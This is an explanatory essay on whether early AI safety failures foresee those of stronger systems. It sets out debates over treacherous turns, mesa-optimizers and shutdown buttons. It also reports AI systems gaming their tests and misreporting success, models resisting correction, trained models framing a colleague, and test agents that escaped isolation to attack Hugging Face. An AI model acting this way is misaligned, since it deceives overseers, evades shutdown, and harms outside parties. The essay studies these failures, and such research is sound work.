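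The agenda explicitly assumed that advanced AI would be qualitatively similar to the machine learning of the day. In its reply to the White House, MIRI called this a "stronger assumption" than the one behind agent foundations. In the talk, published by MIRI, Taylor listed it as the first of three assumptions. The others were that human-level AI would probably arrive within a couple of decades, and that it was a good idea to build AI for limited tasks, such as curing cancer, before more ambitious ones. She was not confident that all three were true, but thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. For people who doubted the first assumption, she argued that the parts of advanced AI that do resemble machine learning are easier to study now and unlikely to become completely irrelevant.

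MIRI considered this scenario unfavorable. A comment on Soares's October 2016 post, *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, described the agenda as a plan for relatively pessimistic circumstances, with little time left and systems not much more principled than deep learning. Amodei and colleagues could build on existing methods for convenience, whereas MIRI was preparing for the possibility that no better methods would replace these.

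Soares said that MIRI's research time was split evenly between its two agendas because new researchers had brought their own views, and that overall strategy had hardly changed. Taylor's own reasons were that few people were preparing for an early arrival of advanced AI, that machine-learning systems are concrete enough to think about, and that she would have found it hard to think about alignment at all without asking how to train a system through feedback.

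### Open Philanthropy's doubts about theory

MIRI approved of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but several of its authors had serious doubts about MIRI's theoretical work. In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, described similar doubts about what MIRI calls "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations that covers decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection and world-models.

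Dewey reconstructed the case for this work as follows. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough. Designers without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be disastrous. He accepted much of this, including that existing theories were unsatisfying. But he thought that if people did little other alignment research, this work, once mature, had only about a 20% chance of significantly helping them build aligned AI. Allowing for other alignment research, he put the chance at about 10%.

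Dewey's main reason was that the theory might not describe real systems. He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone fix or avoid a problem in one. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that nobody could run, was one of the closest examples, and it had not been applicable to real systems. Dewey thought that if advanced AI was going to resemble the machine learning of 2017, early results of this kind should already be useful. Much of his remaining confidence in the research came from the possibility that advanced AI would be quite different.

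On Dewey's account, the same-methods claim therefore supports the paper's experiments and weakens the case for MIRI's theory. MIRI's researchers did not accept that it weakened their case, because they believed that their problems arise for any good reasoner, including neural networks. Dewey objected that a theory can be true of neural networks in principle and still use concepts too remote from how they work to be useful.

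Dewey's other evidence was expert opinion. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisors had reviewed five of MIRI's papers and mostly seen little potential in them for reducing risk. Dewey gave the advisors the most weight. In the later discussion, Wei Dai, an independent researcher on decision theory, observed that all four advisors either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, and might share a blind spot. Dewey had already considered a version of this worry. He thought MIRI's decision theory was very good philosophy, and he blamed social dynamics and poor communication when few professional philosophers took it up. He did not explain AI researchers' doubts the same way, because he had no comparable independent sign that the rest of MIRI's theory was good.

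Dewey preferred to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. He also stated the early-warning claim more clearly than the 2016 paper had. He thought that if a lack of basic theory leaves people open to many unforeseen problems, some informative failures will probably show up in earlier systems, and researchers looking for them will notice. He was fairly sure this would not hold for every failure, and made an exception for those that appear only in a system able to plan around its overseers.

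Soares replied that small early decisions can make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to the C programming language's choice, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security flaws decades later. He did not expect most serious flaws to be catastrophic. He thought the most likely result was a system that did not work, and another was a system so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it. He feared that a careful team would see the misalignment plainly but be unable to fix it in any reasonable time. On this view, people may well get a warning, but it will not help much unless somebody has already done the theoretical work.

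In the same discussion, Dai suspected that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano answered that he was already writing code that people could criticize, and that MIRI would run into many of the same obstacles. For example, the ideal reasoners in MIRI's theories have reliability problems much like those of trained neural networks. He therefore thought both sides should work on the difficulties they shared.

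Dewey wanted the theoretical research to continue. Few others would fund it, and a 10% chance was enough to make him enthusiastic about supporting some of it. He thought MIRI was about the right size.

### What became of the machine-learning agenda

MIRI graded its own progress each year on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). It classed most of the machine-learning agenda under error tolerance and value specification. For 2016, Soares had predicted a 3 in both areas, but MIRI gave them a 1 and a 2. It gave a 5 to logical uncertainty, which it grouped with the study of agents embedded in their environment, largely because Scott Garrabrant and colleagues had found a method for assigning steadily better probabilities to mathematical statements. The comparison is a little unfair because the machine-learning agenda was only months old. For 2017, Soares predicted a 1 in both error tolerance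 and value specification.

Meanwhile MIRI's senior staff became more confident in the agenda's central assumption, that advanced AI would share features with existing machine learning. They concluded in 2017 that human-level AI would probably come sooner than they had thought, partly because AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had gone from losing to weak professionals to beating the best within months, without any large conceptual advance. They thought an earlier arrival made such shared features more likely.

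MIRI cut back the agenda anyway. In *2017 in review* (2018), it explained that the agenda's problems were highly important but had proved "less obviously tractable than our other research agendas thus far". The researchers working on it left for other projects, on good terms with MIRI, and their departure was the main reason MIRI spent less than planned in 2017.

So doubt about the same-methods claim cannot explain the decision. MIRI had deliberately chosen broader and less explored topics than Amodei and colleagues, with fewer existing methods to build on, and its small team made little progress in about a year. This is some evidence for starting with problems connected to existing research, but it shows only that they are easier to work on, not that their solutions will last.

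From 2017, alongside its theoretical work, MIRI pursued new research directions that relied much more on programming and experiment. It kept many of the results private, partly for fear of speeding up the development of advanced AI, so outsiders could not judge how far this work overlapped with the paper's.

MIRI's public research moved closer to two subjects the paper had raised. It published work on the different ways Goodhart's law can operate, and it took up what it called subsystem alignment, the danger that a system's own search for good predictions or plans will produce parts with goals of their own. The paper had touched on this danger in its footnote about sub-agents. MIRI described its decision to work on the problem at all as one of its more significant research shifts of 2017.

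## Why did agent-foundations researchers doubt that early lessons would carry over?

In a talk at Google, Nate Soares recommended "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" but questioned one of its main assumptions. The written version, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, closes by pointing newcomers to "a great paper" from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and Stanford. It also disputes the natural thought that, because "it's all just AI", smarter-than-human systems will need the same safety work as today's systems.

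The other writers in this section argue about the paper's assumptions rather than the paper itself. They mostly don't dispute the same-methods claim, which MIRI's side had nearly granted in 2013, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that what people learn from weak systems will still apply to strong ones.

### Systems that pass every test

Bostrom used the name "treacherous turn" for the case of a machine that behaves well only while its operators can still correct it. The operators can judge such a machine only by its behaviour, so its good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave later. If this argument is sound, the early-warning claim fails for the most dangerous systems. The transferable-work claim is also weaker, because researchers can't tell whether a remedy that appears to work changed the system's goal or only taught the system what they check for.

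*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* records an online debate about these questions from November 2021, which Soares joined. (Rohin Shah later led the 2025 Google DeepMind paper that listed "current paradigm continuation" as an assumption.) Soares named three reasons why a young, weak AI might accept a correction. Its makers may have succeeded in building it to accept corrections. It may already be pursuing what is good. Or it may be pursuing something else and calculate that accepting the correction serves its goal better than risking a shutdown. A test of whether the AI accepts corrections gives the same result in all three cases.

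Some invented numbers show how little a weak test helps. Suppose 20% of candidate systems behave well only because it suits them for now, and a test catches one in ten of these and wrongly rejects none of the others. The share of such systems among those that pass is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.18}{0.98} \approx 18\%$$

Bringing the share below 1% would take 31 independent tests of the same quality. The tests probably would not be independent, since a system that recognised the first as a test would likely recognise the others.

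Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave one of the fuller replies in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He thought that if progress was gradual, people would see attempts at deception that failed or did limited harm well before any system could destroy the world. Even if deceptive systems got away with it 90% of the time, he thought there would be so many systems that people would catch some of them.

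The example supports him. Among 1,000 candidates, the test catches 20 of the 200 deceptive ones. Removing those 20 hardly improves the pool, but developers need only one clear case to learn that their training method produces deceptive systems. With a one-in-ten chance of catching each deceptive candidate, the test has a better than 90% chance of catching at least one if there are 22 or more.

The alarm could fail in two ways. If the 22 systems are copies of one trained model, testing them all may be little better than testing one of them 22 times. Systems also might not start lying until they can do it reliably, so the catch rate would be near zero from the start. Lempel raised this second possibility, but Garfinkel doubted it. He said that children lie a lot even though people often catch them, and that they probably need the practice. He also mentioned a robot gripper that appeared to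 its overseers to be holding an object when it was not. The gripper is weak evidence, because a system can learn a trick that fools its overseers without knowing that it has any. Garfinkel accepted that all his points are weaker if progress is sudden.

He had another objection, which does not depend on speed. The treacherous turn explains why a test might miss a system with a destructive goal, but it gives no reason to expect such a system. In the example, the 20% is an assumption.

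### Where the wrong goals would come from

Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, some of them at MIRI, argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that training may produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which they call a mesa-optimizer, and that its goal need not be the one the designers trained it for. Soares had already made a similar argument in his Google talk, using natural selection as the example. Natural selection shaped brains by one simple standard, genetic fitness, yet people want love, justice and good food. Pursuing these goals promoted survival and reproduction on the ancestral savannah, but no longer reliably did so once people had new options, such as birth control. Soares expected that a powerful system trained as a black box would, by default, have a goal that closely matches its designers' objective in training but diverges sharply from it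 when the system has many more options.

This adds a failure to the paper's five, so it counts against reading those five as the main problems of stronger AI. It also weakens the claim that the work would transfer, since a designer could learn to write perfect objectives and still get a system that pursues something else. The robot in the earlier example, which learned to carry rubbish to the door, had this fault.

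Christiano replied to the evolution argument in 2018. He thought it showed that the problem exists but gave little evidence of how hard it is, because evolution made no effort to avoid it. Unlike evolution, engineers would train a system on cases where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different behaviour, and on cases where nobody seems to be watching. The robot's designers, for instance, could put the bin at the far end of some training offices. He also expected engineers to have an overseer nearly as capable as the system in training, whereas MIRI's replies tended to assume a huge gap between the two. He thought training an AI to accept correction was more like breeding animals for docility than breeding them to care about one precise and complicated thing, and he saw a reasonable chance that people could breed docile superhumans with existing basic methods.

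The first of these replies depends on designers guessing the substitute goals. If ten goals fit the training so far and the designers think of seven, three wrong ones could survive however carefully the designers test for the others. Using an overseer does not depend on guesswork in the same way, but someone must first make the overseer trustworthy, and the system in training can be only slightly more capable than the overseer.

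Garfinkel described another hopeful possibility, without firmly endorsing it. A half-trained system may be sophisticated enough to cause trouble but too crude to represent what its designers want, and further training may take it past this "unhappy valley". On Bostrom's view, by contrast, better understanding makes the problem harder to see. Soares's talk contains an objection to the hopeful view. A system can learn in detail what people mean and use that knowledge to pursue whatever goal it already has, because nothing makes the knowledge change the goal. How much this matters depends on whether training shapes goals and knowledge together, which the evolution example can't settle.

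### Patches and their neighbours

Developers who do catch a system misbehaving can try to repair it, but *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, the wiki where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas on alignment, gives a reason to expect one common kind of repair to keep failing. In the example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. While it is weak, it organizes files and tells jokes. As it improves, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a 100-point penalty for that. It then plans to give them cocaine. Once the programmers have penalized every prohibited drug, it looks for a new one. After further patches, it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and then to advertise it. After the last patch, it goes back to being helpful. It keeps improving until nobody can edit it against its will, and then it notices that it could alter people's brains to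 make them produce opiates themselves.

Suppose an AI scores ordinary helpfulness at 10 points, heroin at 90, cocaine at 88 and a new drug at 87. If the programmers penalize heroin by 100 points, its score falls to −10 and cocaine becomes the best choice. The AI will be helpful only when they have blocked every option that scores more than 10. Each gain in capability adds options, so a system that looks repaired after a patch can need another one after the next upgrade.

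The argument depends on three conditions. The AI must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, so that blocking one route leads it to a similar one. The situation must have too many possible routes for anyone to list, unlike noughts and crosses, where a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square works the same way. And the programmers must be unable to state exactly what they value, unlike in chess, where the rules define a win.

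This argument applies even without deception. In it, the programmers get one clear warning after another, which is compatible with much of the early-warning claim. But their repairs don't last, which contradicts part of the transferable-work claim.

Amodei and colleagues proposed a general penalty on change so that programmers would not have to list forbidden acts, but such a penalty can have loopholes too. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky listed an impact penalty, learned by RL, among the ideas people might try. He said some of its faults would arise only from options available to a very powerful system, such as sending out tiny machines to hide the effects of its actions from people. A cleaning robot in a simulated room has no such option, so testing it could not reveal these faults.

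Christiano largely agreed with the entry, but in a comment he took it as a reason not to build systems that maximize an explicit objective. He expected sensible developers to see that such designs were hopeless and try others. The reply suggested that any advanced system would at some point turn out to be maximizing something over a large space of possibilities. This included the kind Christiano preferred, which takes actions its overseer would approve of. If so, the same difficulty would come back even in designs that nobody had intended to maximize anything.

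### The first attempt that counts

Soares's talk compares aligning advanced AI with three other kinds of engineering. Rockets and aeroplanes both rely on aerodynamics and materials science, but rockets explode far more often than aeroplanes crash because they are under much greater stress and small faults do more damage. Engineers can correct a space probe's software after launch only if its antenna, its receiver and the code that installs corrections all work. A computer system may have a dozen flaws that are harmless individually but dangerous when an attacker finds them all and uses them together. A strong optimizer resembles the attacker because it searches through unusual situations that its designers never pictured.

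Yudkowsky compared AI alignment to rocketry to defend theoretical work in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world where people want to reach the Moon but nobody yet understands orbits. The researchers in it study how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. This has no practical use, but they can't aim a rocket until they understand the simpler case.

The talk also has a small problem of this kind, about a button that suspends an AI. The designer gives the system one score for doing its task and another for being suspended, and the button decides which of them counts. If the task score is higher, the system has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If the suspension score is higher, it has a reason to make them press it. The designer can cancel both incentives by adding a correction to the suspension score:

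$$\theta = \max_{act} \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{normal} \mid act] - \max_{act} \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{suspend} \mid act]$$

If the system can expect at best 0.9 from the task and 1 from being suspended, adding a θ of −0.1 to the second makes both worth 0.9. The system then has no reason to touch the button, but also no reason to keep it working. In effect, it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It would accept an update that deleted the button's code as useless, or build a helper that ignored the button.

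A robot that can't change its own code or build helpers would pass any test of this button. The fault is visible in the formula alone, which is the strongest argument for doing theory first. But this is one example, and Soares admitted that MIRI had found no way to meet all its requirements for such a button.

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* makes the space probe comparison its central argument. He argues that people can learn a great deal from systems too weak to kill them, but will get no second attempt if a system intelligent enough to kill everyone is not aligned. Designers therefore have to train the system while mistakes are still safe and rely on its good behaviour lasting once it is dangerous. Yudkowsky called this a large distributional shift, in effect using one of the 2016 paper's five problems as an objection to the paper's own programme. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*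 (2025), a book for general readers, he and Soares still rested much of their case on the gap between systems that people can safely test and the first that could kill them.

Shah distinguished two readings of "first try." He accepted the weaker one, that people die if they build a superintelligence they can't control and have failed to align it. On the stronger reading, people can learn little about that situation from anything they try on systems they can control. Shah mostly rejected this, but thought it would explain Yudkowsky's confidence if Yudkowsky believed it. Shah saw three possible arguments for it: weak systems might respond well to safety methods only because they lack general intelligence, they might do so only because they are biding their time, or takeoff might be too fast for anyone to study the last harmless systems.

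Yudkowsky did not accept the stronger reading as stated, writing, "It's not that early failures tell you nothing." When the Dartmouth project of the 1950s failed to produce strong AI in a summer, its researchers learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to build AI.

That concession matters because knowing what fails can be valuable. Suppose researchers have 20 candidate remedies, one of which would work on a dangerous system, and experiments on weak systems eliminate 15 that fail even there. If the remedy that works is among the five left, the chance of picking it at random rises from 5% to 20%, although the experiments have not identified it. Christiano went further in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people have to succeed on the first critical attempt, but expected them to learn a lot about alignment by ordinary trial and error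 before it.

Shah also thought early remedies might not have to last. Many methods leave the problem unsolved but raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes deadly. For example, if an AI only writes plans for people to carry out, a lethal plan has to be complicated enough that they don't notice what it will do. Such methods might work until AI could help with safety research, perhaps by labelling the parts of a neural network in words that people understand.

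Yudkowsky thought AI would not become useful enough before it became too dangerous for early methods. In his view, an AI that can do enough to stop everybody else from building a dangerous one is already dangerous itself. He counted labelling neural networks among the ideas people had always planned to try. He said that with better tools, people would have stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill them but still no way to stop it. Shah disagreed with him about the timing, and neither had measured how capable AI must be to become useful enough or too dangerous.

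### Problems that start late

*AGI Ruin* also argues from the order in which problems appear. Yudkowsky expected superintelligent systems to deceive their programmers by deliberately looking better behaved than they are. With no other information, he guessed that this problem would appear about halfway through the list of problems with superintelligence, so about half of them would first arise after AI had begun to deceive people. This is an argument against the same-problems claim, because a list drawn up from weak systems would leave that half out.

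The guess is about where deception falls in the order of problems, not when it starts, so the argument is alarming only if deception starts late. If weak systems begin to deceive people clumsily, as Garfinkel expected, the guess implies that about half of the problems will have appeared by then, while they are still fairly harmless.

One reason to expect sudden novelty was what Soares in 2022 called a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. A year earlier he had told Shah that training constantly teaches the ways of thinking that bring success, because they are useful in all the problems an AI faces, but that the values people want it to have are not built into those problems and have no simple boundary. Yudkowsky expected optimization to carry over from safe situations to deadly ones but "corrigibility"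 to fail. He used that word for the properties that stop a system from resisting its makers after they have built it imperfectly.

Shah doubted that the asymmetry was so strong. He pointed out that nobody would expect a robot trained to drive only blue cars to fail with red ones, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't show that good behaviour will break down. He also thought that a lot of human values are latent in internet text, and that training on people's judgements is not very far from what they value. He saw no particular reason for such a system to be safe, but no strong reason for it to be unsafe either. He later said that a 50% chance of disaster seemed plausible for one scenario with few precautions, and that his own estimate might be 30% but was very unstable.

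Christiano tested the sharp left turn against his own research, which aimed to make an AI report what it knows. Soares had objected that an AI's new abilities might not come from the training process that researchers were watching. Christiano replied with four other places they might come from:

- The AI may run its own search for plans or hypotheses.
- Patterns of thought inside it may compete, so that the ones that gain influence spread.
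- It may reason about how to think better.
- It may create new algorithms that bring alignment problems of their own.

He thought some of these were real difficulties but that none ruined his approach. If researchers had aligned the AI up to that point, it would be trying to stay aligned as it changed. He found Soares's argument too vague to act on and wanted an example of an AI's thinking for which existing work would fail.

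Another researcher objected that describing the problem precisely might be the hard part, and that people who work only on failures they can already describe will miss the ones they haven't thought of. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he did not mean formal. He would have been more persuaded if researchers had tried many methods, seen them fail in a similar way that was hard to explain, and called that pattern a sharp left turn, but the existing methods failed for much more basic reasons. His answer shows that nobody had derived the sharp left turn from experience, but not that it won't happen. An argument about future systems could hardly have had that kind of support in 2022.

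### If failures show early, and if they do not

Together, these arguments create a dilemma for the kind of research that Amodei and colleagues proposed. If dangerous failures show up early, developers will fix them anyway, because faulty products cost them money, and dedicated safety research adds little. If the failures don't show up early, experiments on current systems will miss them. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made the related point in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that people probably survive wherever they can see problems and keep correcting them, and concluded that researchers should concentrate on the cases where that process breaks down.

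Garfinkel's expectations support the first half of the dilemma. He thought that with gradual progress people would notice the problem, have time to work on it, and presumably stop building systems that kept failing in a horrible and confusing way. But he cited climate change as a problem that people saw coming and still did not handle sufficiently, though he thought they were much better off for having seen it. Developers also have less reason to fix a side effect when it harms somebody else.

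Yudkowsky gave Shah a scenario in which a clear warning does no good. DeepMind researchers scale up something like MuZero, the company's game-playing program, until it visibly tries to manipulate people. They understand what this means and know the easy fixes would only hide the signs. But they have no real fix, and AI is getting easier for everyone else to build. Shah agreed that people would be in trouble if alignment was that hard and there was no existing agreement to prevent a race.

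Even an obvious early failure may leave too little time to solve the problem. If a failure becomes obvious three years before it becomes dangerous, and a proper solution takes five years of research, developers who start when it becomes obvious will finish two years late. To finish in time, someone has to start at least two years earlier, when the failure is still minor or only foreseeable, which is what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" asked people to do. Early failures therefore make such research less neglected, but not pointless.

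The second half of the dilemma doesn't account for researchers deliberately causing a failure before it would appear by itself, as the 2016 paper proposed to do with reward hacking. *AGI Ruin* accepts that this is possible, but argues that it would be enough only if researchers foresaw all the dangerous problems, produced each one early in the right form, and found solutions that worked on the real problems later. Yudkowsky remarked that this "sounds possibly kinda hard".

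How hard it is depends mostly on the number of problems. Suppose researchers have an 80% chance of foreseeing any given problem, a 70% chance of reproducing it faithfully if they foresee it, and a 60% chance that their solution then carries over. They will solve one problem with a probability of

$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \approx 0.34$$

The chance of solving every problem falls to about 4% if there are three independent problems, all of them deadly, and to about 2 in 100,000 if there are ten. Even if each step succeeded 95% of the time, researchers would solve all ten only about 21% of the time. But if the late problems are variations on one or two that already exist, the solutions will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of solving them all will be much closer to the figure for a single problem. Christiano thought the other problems he could see closely resembled those of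 ordinary machine learning. Yudkowsky expected many problems to be new.

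## Did the five problems appear in later systems?

The systems built in the decade after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" provide a test of the same-problems claim, that the paper's five failures would recur as AI became stronger. They can't settle the broader disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because none of them is a superintelligence.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers compared systems that differed in size or training, so they could tell what made a failure more common. The rest comes from incident reports, which establish that something happened but seldom how often. Names can also mislead, since *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. But the robot that learned to carry rubbish to the door, a case of goal misgeneralization, had a sound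 reward, and a more accurate one would not have changed what it learned.

### Boats, traffic and insulin

In December 2016, six months after the paper came out, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an example of reward hacking at OpenAI. OpenAI had used RL to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

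Suppose, for example, that the course takes 96 seconds and has 30 targets worth 10 points each, so a racer who hits them all scores 300. An agent that circles the lagoon every 8 seconds, hitting three targets each time, scores 360 in the same 96 seconds. Google DeepMind (2020) described the points as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps meant to make the real goal easier to learn. Such a reward can change which strategy is best. An agent too weak to find the lagoon would probably have kept racing, and the score would have looked like a good measure of how well it raced.

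The boat race example has no weaker agent for comparison, but Pan and colleagues compared weaker and stronger agents in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They enlarged the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. The agents hacked five of the nine faulty rewards, and for four of those five, the intended reward dropped suddenly at a particular network size.

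In one traffic task, the researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged a car they controlled onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and kept it there. For example, 20 cars travelling at 30 metres per second might slow to 27 to let in a car doing 25. The average speed would then be 26.9, compared with 28.6 if the car stood still. The reward is therefore higher when the car never joins, even though its passengers are stuck.

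Average speed was an unusually bad measure because it tended to rise when the intended reward fell. In most of the other cases Pan and colleagues checked, hacking occurred even though the faulty reward had a strong positive correlation with the intended one. A designer who compared the two rewards beforehand would have found little wrong.

Some of the five cases depend on what the researchers chose to call the intended reward. In the epidemic task, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They scored worse on the intended reward only because it also counted the political cost of restricting people before the danger was visible. In the diabetes task, the intended reward was low cost. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk further, but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more. Both agents neglected something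 that people care about, as the 2016 paper predicted, but neither exploited a loophole as the boat did. In the remaining four cases, larger networks did not reduce the intended reward. In one version of Riverraid, they flew better and did well on both measures. The experiments therefore support the forecast that hacking can grow with capability, and can do so abruptly, but not that it always will.

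### Language models that game their tests

By the mid-2020s the most capable systems were language models. Developers increasingly trained them further by RL on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a program can check. Models trained this way, called reasoning models, usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

The boat-racing agent received points for each target while it learned. A language model receives no reward while a customer or tester is using it, so if it games a check, its earlier training made that behaviour likely. Many researchers call both behaviours reward hacking, although the cause is harder to establish for the language model.

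In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests the most capable AI models, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had gamed realistic software-engineering tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that METR released only three of the tasks and concentrated on one model. They built eight test settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, a model plays a customer-service agent that is supposed to send every customer a rating link but can leave it out when the customer is angry. In another, the model has to reach a sales quota and can do so by logging invalid sales. Every leading model they tested gamed at least some of its attempts in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models did so least often.

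To find out whether RL caused the gaming, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first further with RL. The second model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A 170% increase would take a model from gaming 10% of its attempts to gaming 27%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

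Two features of the design make the figures less exact than they look. Some of the models without RL could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat, so part of the increase reflects a greater ability to cheat rather than a greater tendency to do so. In two settings, the researchers measured gaming as a difference between two rates and counted negative differences as zero, so chance variation can only raise the result.

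*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supports the finding with a different set of tasks. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained by RL from DeepSeek-V3, hacked at substantially higher rates than V3 on these tasks. The two studies are not fully independent, because DeepSeek-V3 is also the starting model in one of the four pairs. Even so, they are the best evidence that the training method the 2016 paper warned about still produces the failure it described.

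They are weaker evidence that the failure grows with capability in general. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let models reason for longer, all six they compared gamed their tasks more often, but the margins of error overlapped for three. Each model also gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting. *SpecBench* found that stronger coding agents had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden test results.

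*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put language models into the AI Safety Gridworlds, which researchers had built for RL agents in 2017. Without any training on the tasks, the models earned high visible reward but did badly on the hidden safety objectives. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the environment. The older agents had no way to learn about an objective that their reward left out, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people value. Amodei had hoped that later systems would have this kind of common sense. These results suggest that having it is not enough, although a model told only to earn the visible reward may fail the hidden objective because it is following instructions.

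### A score that depends on how testers count cheating

METR (2026), a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found that gaming was common enough to spoil its estimate of the model's 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to score better. In one task, the model obtained hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

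METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks then had no data.

For example, suppose the model makes ten attempts at tasks of the same length, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers exclude the four attempts. Its time horizon is then respectively shorter than, longer than, or equal to that length.

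METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. Based on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI shared, it thought that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. That ranking is not a controlled comparison, because the models differ in many ways, and METR thought that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions also affect how often a model cheats.

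### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

The 2016 paper treated each hack as a local fault. On this view, a robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing dirt does not become more likely to lie about something else. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei now leads, reported a wider effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave language models information about possible hacks and then trained them by RL on programming tasks in which the hacks worked. The models that learned to hack also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming.

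Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the study exactly, because the company had not released its models or all the details of its training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, therefore ran a similar study on four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one version, they described the hacks in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to hack in most of the training runs. In the other version, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that described the hacks, and did not mention the hacks in the prompt. Two of the four models learned to hack.

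The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged each model's results over six tests. The worst model trained on the invented documents averaged 12.8%, but most of that came from one test, in which it framed a colleague in 65% of cases. Its average on the other five was 2.4%. A second run of the same model, differing only in its random starting point, framed the colleague in 39% of cases. Training on the documents made two of the models misbehave more even before any RL, which Anthropic had not found. The worst model also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour when trained without working hacks, so it is unclear how much of the 12.8% came from hacking.

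Together, the two studies make it likely that learning to hack can spread to other conduct, though how often depends on details nobody has worked out. For the same-problems claim, hacking is a familiar failure, but its spread is a consequence that the 2016 paper did not list. The spread also bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about goals, since a designer who looked only for hacked tasks would miss what else the training had taught.

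### Agents that acted on real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and METR each published an account in August. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and bring back a hidden answer. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the specialists who built the test had suspected some tasks might be impossible.

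The agents were trying to get a passing score. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Within hours they could produce the hidden answer to any task without solving it. But they expected the automatic scorer to also check how they had obtained the answer, and METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

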